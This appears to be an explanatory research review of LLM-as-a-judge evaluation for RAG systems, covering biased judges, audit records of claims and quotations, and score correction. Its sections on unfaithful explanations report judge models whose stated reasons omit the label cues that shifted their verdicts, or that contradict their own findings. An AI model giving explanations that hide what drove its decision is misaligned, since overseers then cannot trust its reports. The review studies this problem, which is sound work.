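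Some of what influences a score may never be put into words. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines a judge's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word. A judge is biased if changing surface features systematically changes its score when the content stays the same, and the study identifies a direction in the hidden state along which this bias is concentrated. Developers can look for such a direction only if they have access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out their models don't usually provide.

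These companies also withhold much of the text their models write. Many recent judges are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning (the "reasoning tokens" in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide) before they reply. Anthropic's documentation states that developers never see Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary, and that many models omit even the summary by default. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes OpenAI and Google as showing summaries too. A developer may therefore see only the explanation beside the score, even if the judge wrote several pages before deciding.

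### Labels that move the verdict and go unmentioned

A researcher can show that an explanation leaves out something that affected the verdict only by controlling that factor. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with made-up statements about the texts being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The prompt ended with a statement about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the statements and ran the judge again on the same texts in the same order.

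They report two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. The verdict shift rate is

VSR = F(new, old) − F(old, new)

where F is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text, and the brackets give the labels on the first and second texts. A judge that ignored the labels would score 0.

On the ELI5 questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift rate of 30 percentage points. None of its explanations mentioned the date. They cited qualities such as clarity or completeness instead. Gemini's shift rate was 16 points, and its explanations didn't acknowledge the date either.

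Marioriyad and colleagues describe the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but their formula subtracts one share from another, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts must have changed. In tests of source labels, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "unknown" by 18 points. It favoured "human" over "LLM" answers to the ELI5 questions by only 4 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The explanations never mentioned these labels either.

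*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that covers six judges and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Its date results for GPT-4o are the same as the earlier paper's, so the two are best counted as one finding. The table shows the effect of the date labels on five of the judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift, questions | Acknowledged | Shift, stories | Acknowledged |
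| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. Education labels had the largest single effect, shifting Qwen3's choice of story by 74 points towards the "educated" author. Qwen3 mentioned education in 13% of its explanations.

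Qwen3's results on the questions show that a judge can mention the dates and still be influenced by them. It mentioned them in 57% of its explanations but still shifted by 32 points, slightly more than GPT-4o. A reader of the explanations that mentioned the dates would at least know that the date might have mattered.

But an explanation that mentions a factor isn't necessarily faithful. On the ELI5 questions, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, although the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points. A judge can apparently mention a factor that made no overall difference. The acknowledgment rate also counts explanations for pairs where the label changed nothing and didn't need to be mentioned, so 57% is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's rate of zero is much clearer, because the model changed at least 30 verdicts and gave the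 reason for none of them.

Following the date label was less clearly a mistake. Someone comparing two explanations of what causes stomach ulcers would reasonably prefer one from 2025 to one from 1950, because the accepted explanation has changed since then. The researchers treat the labels as irrelevant because the dates are invented and the texts stay the same, but GPT-4o was not given that information. Its explanation should still have mentioned the date, even if its preference was sensible.

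The results may not apply to RAG. The labels were blunt, there were only 100 pairs per dataset, the models are now old, and the judges had no retrieved passages. Having a passage to check should reduce the labels' influence, as it seems to reduce self-preference. But retrieved passages often come with dates, authors and file names, so a judge may regularly see real labels of this kind. The prompt in both studies also asked for the choice before the reason. If the reason had come first, the judges might have mentioned the labels more often or relied on them less.

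### What happens when someone corrects the labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, started from the difficulty that nobody can observe everything that determines a verdict. They tested instead for what they call cue invariance:

P(v | T, C) = P(v | T)

Here v is the verdict, T is the texts and C is the labels. The verdict should be equally likely with or without the labels, and the explanation should stay much the same. This tests whether labels influence a judge, which isn't quite the same as testing whether its explanations are faithful. A judge that followed a label would fail even if its explanation faithfully reported the label's influence.

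Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries of the same document. Under five conditions, labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive method.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
| --- | --- |
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Correct labels |
| Flip | The two labels swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels, then the correct ones after the first verdict |

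To isolate the effect of the labels, most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model, so that neither summary was better. Two people checked 100 pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges never declared a tie and chose the first summary about half the time. With the "true" labels, which credited the first summary to a language model, they chose it 75–100% of the time. In the Reveal-After condition, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts after seeing the corrected labels. Judges that had to record quoted evidence and then score from it changed 5–22%.

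The published counts don't fit a simple preference for whichever summary has the language model label. With the labels swapped, the judges still chose the first summary 75–100% of the time. Mistral 7B chose it every time under both the true and the swapped labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction. If the Reveal-After test used the same pairs, the correction itself may have prompted the change, more than the content of the labels. The verdicts clearly depended on something other than the summaries, but it isn't certain what.

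Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether the explanation changed when swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. By an automatic measure, 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama's leaned towards the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges. The paper reports that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, any value above 0.5 means that the embeddings of the two explanations point in opposing directions. That is hard to believe of two comments on the same pair of summaries, so the reported size of the drift is doubtful.

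The researchers conclude that having judges work through named criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) before deciding often made them more susceptible to the labels. Adding the true labels raised the share of verdicts for the first summary by 55–71 points with the criteria and by 29–51 points without them. Part of that gap arises because judges with criteria had called 71–84% of the unlabelled pairs ties, which left much more room for the share to rise. With the labels, these judges chose the first summary 66–92% of the time, which is no worse than the 75–100% under the ordinary prompt.

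A separate test, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, gives stronger evidence against giving the judge criteria. Between 48% and 70% of the explanations written with criteria reflected the padding, for example by treating it as detail, compared with 30–55% under the ordinary prompt. A list of criteria seems to give the judge more ways to justify a preference. But the test covered only summaries and models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

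### Reasoning before the verdict

Current reasoning models write far more before giving a verdict, so their written reasoning might better show how they reached it. Several recent tests give reason for caution, although most of them don't involve judging.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under pressure to abandon their answers. Reasoning helped Qwen3 32B resist, and on one set of questions it abandoned its answer 12% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. But in about half of the cases where it reasoned and still abandoned its answer (50–55% on three sets of questions), its reasoning had reached the right answer before it gave a different one.

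Something similar can happen with a judge that collects its own evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to check whether a program had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but a false note from an "expert" contradicted this, and the judge failed the program. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. The written record is useful here because it shows that the verdict conflicts with the judge's own finding, which a reader couldn't tell from the score alone.

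Telling a judge to reason step by step, or warning it about a bias, doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge's prompt included an earlier score for the text it was grading. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced that score's influence in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them. This could matter for a developer who has a judge regrade a revised answer with the old score still in the prompt.

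The final explanation may also misrepresent the reasoning that produced the score. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not acknowledge how their own reasoning influences their outputs. How much models disclose also seems to depend on where and how they receive a hint about the preferred answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). That study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the reasoning, and its faithfulness rates depend on which model does the labelling, so measurements of faithfulness can have the same problems as other judgements made by models.

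A popular way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer does not necessarily mean the reasoning was unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong leaning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its leaning was weak. A judge might mark "five days" unsupported with or without written reasoning because the case is easy, and its reasoning could still be accurate.

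There seems to be no published test that swaps labels on retrieved answers and uses the strongest models of 2026 as judges. Explanations from newer models may show more of how the score was reached, but the tests above give no strong reason to assume so.

### What an explanation is still good for

Asking a judge for reasons can improve its scores even if the reasons are unfaithful. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed more closely with people. This is consistent with the second formula above, where a rationale written first becomes part of the input to the verdict. Someone who only wants more accurate scores has little reason to care whether the rationale fully explains them.

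An explanation can also help a reader find a real error, but judges sometimes pick the right answer without saying what was wrong with the other one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. It checked whether the explanations for correct verdicts identified the error, or at least a relevant point of comparison, instead of just restating the verdict. On a hard subset, 92% of these explanations did so for Claude Haiku 4.5, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

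Those percentages are very rough. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, and Li and colleagues treat the measure as exploratory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanations and agreed with one human annotator on 92% of a sample, but the annotator could see Claude's labels. In that sample it erred only by being too strict, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

If the shop's judge writes that "any item" contradicts the rule on sale items, the shop can compare the two sentences and fix the chatbot, whether or not the contradiction lowered the mark. The explanation is useful because it points to evidence, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the judge decided.

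Many explanations cite no evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3 14B, which had to judge another model's answers before it could search for evidence. It accepted an answer that named the wrong actor for a voice role, calling the claim "a well-documented fact". It also confirmed that the flag of Chad is a single green rectangle, which was Libya's flag. After a web search, the judge reversed both verdicts. Its first explanations sounded as confident as the corrected ones and gave the reader nothing to look up.

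Chehbouni and colleagues object that the studies that asked judges for reasons never tested whether those reasons were faithful. Some didn't evaluate the explanations at all, and others checked only whether they were coherent or stable. In measurement theory, this establishes face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. The criticism is fair when someone offers such explanations as evidence of how a judge works. It doesn't undermine the finding that scores improved, which rests on comparisons with people's grades. It also doesn't count against an explanation that quotes the faulty sentence, since a reader can check that sentence directly.

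### How people and other models respond to explanations

Explanations that only look plausible would do little harm if readers treated them as claims to check. Palod and colleagues tested how people use explanations when they can't check the answer. Participants, in five groups of 25, saw eight AI answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and decided which to accept. Half of the answers were wrong.

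| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which is also the closest to a judge's usual rationale. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 decisions on wrong answers, so the rise from 54% to 58% and the fall to 47% could both easily be chance.

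Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument favourably 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5%. DeepSeek R1 had produced both the answers and the full reasoning. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments for those answers afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answers.

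*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones. Links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, and inconsistencies within an explanation could do the same.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports more favourable results, though on a different task from grading answers. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. With model-written explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The two sets of results are compatible because, if a model is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to agree with it will make them more accurate but also more likely to miss its errors.

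Explanations can also mislead a second model brought in to check them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) attached explanations to wrong answers and showed them to 14 judges that handle images as well as text. Plausible explanations cut the rate at which the judges rejected the wrong answers by about 13 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones had no greater effect than plain ones. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. They accepted only 10% when the added explanation had the same format but was empty.

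How well a second model detects unfaithful explanations depends heavily on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that language models gave for denying requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, three judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings hardly distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUROC 0.54–0.56). When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67.

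The shop can run the same kind of test on its own judge without a second model. If the judge's explanation attributes the low mark to the words "any item", the developer can change them to "any full-price item" and have the judge grade both versions several times to allow for random variation. A higher mark would support the explanation. If the mark stays at 2, either another fault is enough to keep it there or "any item" was not the cause.

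## Which methods tie a score to evidence a reader can check?

Changing "any item" to "any full-price item" and grading again tests one explanation of one score. Some methods make the score itself easier to check by replacing one large judgement with many small ones and saving each of them. A reader can then see each decision, the text the judge relied on and how much the decision changed the score. A program calculates the total from the saved decisions, so readers don't have to trust the judge's explanation of it. It is still just as hard to see why the model made each small decision.

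### An audit record for the shop's answer

Ragas faithfulness already produces a list of claims with a verdict on each. A fuller record adds the passage text each verdict is based on and the verdict's effect on the score. For the shop's answer, that record might look like this.

| Line | Claim in the answer | Text quoted from the passage | Verdict | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
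| 1 | Customers can return items within 30 days | "Items may be returned within 30 days" | Supported | Adds 1/3 |
| 2 | Any item qualifies | "sale items are excluded" | Contradicted | Adds 0 |
| 3 | The refund arrives in five days | None | No support found | Adds 0 |

The total is 1/3. The record should also name the judge model, the prompt, the version of the passage and the formula, so someone else can rerun the grading.

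Suppose the shop's manager doubts line 1. A text search finds the quotation word for word in the passage, but the passage continues "with a receipt", which the judge left out. The manager changes the verdict to unsupported, and the program recalculates the score as 0/3.

A colleague might object that the 30-day limit is correct. If the shop's grading rule covers missing conditions, it settles the dispute. If it doesn't, the shop needs to amend the rule and regrade its other answers. Either way, the dispute is over three words of the passage and a third of the score, which is much easier to argue about than whether an answer deserves 2 out of 5.

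*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, uses the term "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but stops supporting it once a reader learns of a missing condition. An accurate quotation can therefore mislead. The paper's proposed method doesn't solve this problem, so a record should link to the whole passage.

A dispute over line 3 should fail. The manager may know that refunds do take five days, but groundedness depends on the retrieved passages, and the manager has found a gap in them. The record has no line for the missing receipt, because it lists only what the answer contains.

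### A quotation for every claim

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Zeval*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write a record of this kind in one call. The prompt sets out these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each make one point, make sense alone and don't overlap.
2. Mark each claim as supported or unsupported by the reference text.
3. Copy out the sentences that support or contradict the claim, or leave the list empty if the text doesn't address it.
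4. Write a short analysis of how the text bears on the claim.

The output is in JSON, and the score is the share of claims marked as supported. The reference text is the retrieved passages for groundedness and a reference answer for correctness.

Training needed no human labels. For each of 5,500 questions, the researchers generated one answer in the normal way from a passage and three that they steered progressively further away from it. They assumed that this order matched the order of groundedness. The judge then graded several of these answers together and earned a reward:

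- 1 + 0.5 × q if its scores put the answers in the right order
- 0 if the order was wrong
- −0.5 if the output broke the required format

Here q measures how exactly the quotations match the reference text. It is the length of the longest run of words that a quotation shares with the text, divided by the quotation's length and averaged over all quotations. The reward doesn't depend on whether a quotation supports its claim, so an exact copy of an irrelevant sentence would get the maximum q. Even so, the model's quotations supported their claims better as training went on, according to a separate checking model.

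The trained judge picked the more grounded answer 98.4% of the time on the 50 pairs of answers that Es and colleagues used to test Ragas, with ties counted as failures. Even ROUGE reached 90% on that test. A harder test measured how well differences in correctness scores correlated with people's preferences on the 280 pairs from the RAGChecker study. The trained judge's correlation was 0.501, up from 0.427 before training and level with RAGChecker running on GPT-4o (0.499), which costs more. Qwen2.5 72B, given the same prompt but without that training, did slightly better, at 0.521.

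The quotations contributed very little to this. When Li and colleagues trained a version that listed claims and verdicts but no evidence or analysis, the correlation fell only from 0.501 to 0.489, and two rank-based measures barely changed (0.452 in both cases, and 0.354 against 0.353). These differences are too small to give much support to their conclusion that more detailed reasoning helps. The better reason to ask for quotations is that a reader can check them.

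In one of their examples, the question is what the PlayStation 3 cost when it first came out, and the reference answer gives the announced prices of the two models, $499 and $599. Answer A says the text doesn't mention the price. Answer B says the same, but adds both prices "according to other sources", with a release date in November 2006. People much preferred B. The trained judge gave A a score of 0 and B a score of 3/4, so it ranked the two answers in the same order as people did.

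The lines behind B's score are weaker. Two of its three supported claims combine a price with the release date, but the sentence quoted as evidence contains no date. The third is that the text doesn't mention the launch price, a claim the judge had just rejected in answer A. If a strict reader corrects all three lines, B also scores 0 and the two answers tie, so the judge agreed with people only because it was lenient. It would be better to split the date from the prices, since B would then have two supported claims out of five and would still win. A reader can work this out from the record, but not from the score of 0.75 alone.

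### A fixed sequence of questions about each sentence

Evaluating a long report with citations requires more than a list of claims, because a sentence can be true and relevant but badly sourced. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposed ARGUE, a framework that scores each sentence based on the answers to eight yes-or-no questions.

| What the questions establish | Effect on the score |
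| --- | --- |
| The cited document doesn't support the sentence | Penalty |
| The document supports it, but the information isn't on the list of nuggets | None |
| The document supports it, and it answers a nugget question | Reward |
| It has no citation and needs none, like an introduction | None |
| It has no citation but needs one | Penalty the first time the claim appears |
| It states that some information doesn't exist | Reward or penalty, depending on whether the list includes that absence |

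The framework's worked example is a 16-sentence report on how two films competed to be the highest-grossing of all time. Five sentences earn a reward and none earns a penalty. The other 11 don't count toward precision, so precision is 5/5. The report answers three of the five nugget questions, so recall is 3/5. The sentence-by-sentence record lets a reader see that the perfect precision is based on only five sentences and doesn't mean that all 16 had good sources.

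*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) implements the framework in software. A program answers the questions that need only a lookup, such as whether a sentence has a citation. It can also look up whether the cited document contains an answer to a nugget question. A language model answers the rest yes or no, including whether the document supports the sentence. Some nuggets require every listed answer, and others accept any one of them. Weighted recall counts a vital nugget as 1 and an okay nugget as 0.5. A web viewer shows the verdicts for each sentence and nugget, so a developer can trace a low score to the sentences that caused it.

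Auto-ARGUE's questions follow a clear sequence, but the model can answer them incorrectly. Its rankings agreed only moderately with the manual ones at RAGTIME. For single topics, Lawrie and colleagues found that its scores correlated with the manual scores at 0.60 for nugget coverage and 0.44 for sentence support. A developer who opens the viewer to investigate one report should expect to find wrong verdicts.

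Breaking up the judgement doesn't guarantee a useful record either. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues describe entering several judges in a 2026 contest to reproduce the assessors' ranking of RAGTIME systems. The organisers' entry, Auto-ARGUE, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.64. A small model that checked only whether the first cited document supported each sentence reached 0.56. A five-item checklist reached 0.30, not far above the 0.22 from ranking reports by length. A language model wrote the checklist and returned only the number of items each report satisfied, so a reader couldn't see which items those were. The checklist also ignored citations, which mattered a lot in the official ranking. Different students built the judges with different models and prompts, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one design choice.

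### People write the list, and the model matches

Auto-ARGUE depends on its nuggets, and people wrote them for the tests above. *DoGMaTiQ* therefore describes the results as only partly automated. Dietz treats that human part as the main safeguard, and her prototype annotation tool divides the work as follows:

1. An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important text or writes notes.
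2. The expert labels each point as a must-have, a should-have or something to avoid.
3. A model rewrites the point as a standard question, which the expert can edit.
4. The tool shows which answers the model would match to that question, with quotations and grades, before the expert saves it.
5. The model grades every answer against the finished list, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking.

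In the paper's example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. The model turns this into a question about how global demand has contributed to crime there. The expert decides that the point matters before the model does anything, which avoids the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

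The "avoid" label lets a grader deduct points when an answer contradicts a rule, whereas strict vital recall scores a contradiction the same as an omission. Suppose the shop's manager lists the 30-day limit and the sale-item exclusion as must-haves worth 2 points each, the receipt as a should-have worth 1, and any promise to take back sale items as an error that loses 2. These weights are invented, since Dietz leaves them to the user. The chatbot's answer earns 2 points for the limit and loses 2 for "any item", so it scores 0 out of 5. An answer that gave only the 30-day limit would score 2.

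With this design, experts who start from the systems' answers can easily overlook a point that every system missed. They can also adjust the weights after seeing the ranking, so they could keep adjusting until the ranking matched their expectations, and it would then no longer be evidence for those expectations. Dietz reports no user study, so nobody knows whether experts write better lists, or write them faster, with the tool than without it.

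The underlying division of labour is better supported. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe a TREC 2025 track in which systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers judge whether a news article was trustworthy. For each of 30 articles, three assessors researched the topic on the open web and wrote questions that a good report should answer. One of them merged the lists into at most ten questions, each with a short answer and a link to a source. For an article from The Verge, one question was what The Verge is.

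Questions are worth 4, 2 or 1 points depending on their importance, and a report's score is

S = (1/W) × Σ w_q × c_q

where w_q is the weight of question q, W is the sum of the weights, and c_q is the average credit for that question's listed answers. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5, and a missing or contradicted answer 0. The track reports contradictions as a separate score.

Assessors first matched the reports to the lists by hand, and a language model then repeated the matching. The two rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.87. In a second task, where systems proposed questions for a reader to investigate, tau was 0.68. The model and the assessors used the same lists, so these figures don't measure the quality of the lists. Three other assessors might have chosen different questions and ranked the systems differently. The ARGUE framework explicitly treats nuggets as opinions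 about what belongs in a report, not as facts.

### From scores to repairs

Companies often want evaluation records that engineers can use to decide what to fix. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) describe a judge they built at Dell to produce such records for technical support conversations. The judge receives the conversation so far, the subject and description of the case, the retrieved passages and the new answer. The prompt forbids it to use any other knowledge. In one call it returns eight scores between 0 and 1, each with a brief justification, in a fixed JSON layout. If the output doesn't fit the layout, the program retries a limited number of times and then sets the case aside for inspection.

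Some of the eight qualities are specific to support work, such as whether the answer reproduces commands, file paths and error codes exactly, and whether its steps respect the constraints of the case. If the retrieval score is low, an engineer knows to check the search system. Good grounding with low helpfulness suggests a problem with how the assistant writes.

The total is a weighted sum, with 0.20 for grounding, 0.15 each for retrieval correctness and helpfulness, and 0.10 for each of the other five. Because the weights are published, a reader can see that an answer with no grounding can still score 0.80 if it is perfect in every other way, which a company might not want. A single holistic score would hide this. But the scores are less detailed than a list of claims. A grounding score of 0.7 isn't a count of anything, so a reader who disagrees with it has no specific entry to correct.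 The judge is also told not to use outside knowledge, but nothing in the output proves that it followed this instruction.

Two experts checked 60 answers, and the judge agreed with them 88% of the time on grounding, 91% on identifiers and 84% on whether the steps fitted the case. These are raw agreement rates, and average identifier scores were between 0.93 and 0.96, so a judge that never reported an identifier error might have matched the experts nearly as often. When Chhabra and colleagues switched the judge from GPT-4 to Llama 3.3 70B, the same answering model still led. On short questions, its lead was 0.02 under GPT-4, which could have been chance, and 0.06 under Llama, which was statistically significant.

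*RAGXplain* also writes repair advice. GPT-5 mini scores each answer on six qualities and explains each score. For each quality, the program picks 20 answers with low, middling and high scores, and GPT-5.1 reads them and describes the recurring faults. A final model call combines these descriptions with the system's settings to produce a ranked list of repairs. Each repair comes with a suspected cause, example cases and instructions, so a developer can read the cases before accepting the diagnosis.

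The researchers tested this on five sets of questions. They ran a standard RAG system, followed the advice once by hand, and ran the system again. On ASQA, for instance, they combined keyword search with embedding search, added a reranker, raised the number of passages from 5 to 10, and told the model to answer first and use only its sources. The judge's scores rose on all five sets, by 0.08 to 0.32 for context recall and by 0.05 to 0.27 for groundedness.

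These gains are hard to interpret because the judges that diagnosed the faults also graded the repairs, on the same questions. F1, which here measures word overlap with reference answers and doesn't involve the judges, rose on three sets but fell on the other two, from 0.45 to 0.33 and from 0.52 to 0.40. The researchers attribute the drops to short reference answers, which lower the F1 of longer but correct responses. This is plausible, but the main evidence of improvement on those two sets is then the judges' own scores. The researchers also made no comparison with a developer who made standard upgrades, such as adding more passages and a reranker, without reading any explanations. Those upgrades might have helped just as much. The researchers acknowledge the need for separate test questions and such a comparison.

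It was checked against only two annotators, who each labelled a different set of 50 answers. Tau between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.65 for answer relevance to 0.95 for context recall. Because no answer was labelled by both annotators, these figures can't be compared with how well the annotators agreed with each other.

### What splitting can break

Every method that counts claims relies on a model to separate them correctly. Two recent manual checks suggest that models usually do so. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which grades answers about animal health, found problems in 11 of 120 extracts, five of which had slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits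 changed the scores of the affected extracts by an average of 0.07, and the average over all 120 by 0.006.

Those errors have little effect on an average score but can have a large effect on the score for one answer. For example, "Sale items are excluded, but customers can exchange them" might become "customers can exchange them", which doesn't show what "them" refers to, so the verdict depends on a guess. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a claim with several parts stays whole, the checking model tends to accept it on evidence for only some of the parts. A judge could pass "any item within 30 days" because the passage supports the "30 days" part.

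Even splitting a claim perfectly may not improve the verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. A Qwen3 14B model then decided whether each whole rumour was true. Splitting helped significantly when each small claim came with its own marked sentences. When every small claim came with the same full set of evidence, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. The same happened on two other collections.

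Ragas works in the second way, giving the judge all the retrieved passages for every claim. RAG-Zeval requires separate evidence for each claim, but the judge has to find it, whereas annotators found it for Akhter and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because deciding whether a rumour is true differs from counting supported claims. Their finding does fit earlier results cited in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), where splitting text into claims didn't consistently improve checking across models and text lengths.

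Small errors can also accumulate, depending on how the program combines the verdicts. Suppose a judge correctly accepts each grounded claim 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the score is the share of claims judged supported, an answer with ten grounded claims will score 0.95 on average. But if a single "unsupported" verdict fails the whole answer, the judge will wrongly fail about 40% of such answers (1 − 0.95^10). Akhter and colleagues found that declining to decide on an uncertain claim harmed the final verdict less than guessing wrongly. A record could therefore include "unclear" as a verdict, and a person could review those lines.

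### Whether checkable scores are more accurate

The evidence that traceable methods judge better is mixed. In the earlier Ragas experiment, checking each claim beat a single 0-to-10 score by a wide margin. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 50 questions with newer judges, counting ties as half correct. With GPT-4o, a prompt from the ARES framework that scored the whole answer directly was 95.6% accurate, compared with 94.0% for Ragas and 93.3% for RAGChecker. With Llama 3.1 70B, RAGChecker was more accurate than ARES, at 96.2% to 92.0%. Neither approach has a clear advantage on this test because the results depend so much on the judge model.

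RAGChecker clearly led on the harder correctness test, where its correlation with people's preferences was 0.499 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.382 for ARES. But the comparison is rough because ARES has no correctness metric, so its figure comes from whichever of its other metrics correlated best with those preferences. In Tran and colleagues' development data, a plain 1-to-5 relevance rating matched the reference ranking for nugget coverage slightly better than any of their decomposed judges (0.69 against at most 0.67). This is also weak evidence, because the reference came mostly from Auto-ARGUE rather than people.

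The stronger argument for these records is that they help people find errors, but it still rests on examples like the PlayStation one. Neither *RAG-Zeval* nor *Auto-ARGUE* tested whether readers find more of a judge's mistakes with the full record than with only a score, and Dietz's tool has no such test either. The benefit depends on people opening the passages. A neat table of quotations could also make a wrong verdict more convincing, much as one-sided arguments seemed persuasive to participants in the study by Palod and colleagues.

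### Who pays for the record

Model calls are usually the smaller expense. Chhabra and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.014 per answer, or about $6.60 for 469 answers. RAGXplain's full process, including the repair advice, cost $3.86 for 500 answers. Costs rise quickly if a method checks each claim against each document separately. Checking ten claims against five documents takes 50 calls, compared with one for a holistic score. RAG-Zeval avoids the repeated calls by writing the whole record at once, although training it took about 20 hours on eight specialised processors.

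Experts' time costs far more. At RAGTIME, assessors developed 61 report requests, but the published assessment covers only 34. They compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets, all from reports of up to 2,000 characters. The organisers judged that assessing the 10,000-character reports by hand would cost too much, so Auto-ARGUE graded those using the assessors' nuggets.

Letting models write the nuggets saves time but can produce unwieldy lists. In RAGTIME's trial round, models wrote the questions from text that assessors had highlighted, and the lists averaged 146 questions per request. In the main round, assessors wrote the questions, and the average was 16. If every question counts equally, one vital omission lowers the score by about 6 percentage points on the shorter list and by less than 1 on the longer one.

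A human-written list can grade any number of systems on the same question, so the shop's manager could reasonably write lists for the 50 questions customers ask most. For questions without a list, the shop has only the record of claims and quotations, which can't show what an answer left out.

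## How should a judge's scores be used when a decision depends on them?

Suppose the shop has to decide whether to release a new version of its chatbot. The judge passes 90% of the new version's answers as grounded, compared with 94% of the old version's. Besides comparing these percentages, the shop has to allow for the judge's mistakes, the small number of test questions, and any answers the judge failed to grade.

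### Correcting a pass rate

A judge flags an answer either because it has caught an ungrounded one or because it has raised a false alarm. If u is the true share of ungrounded answers, then

flagged share = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives

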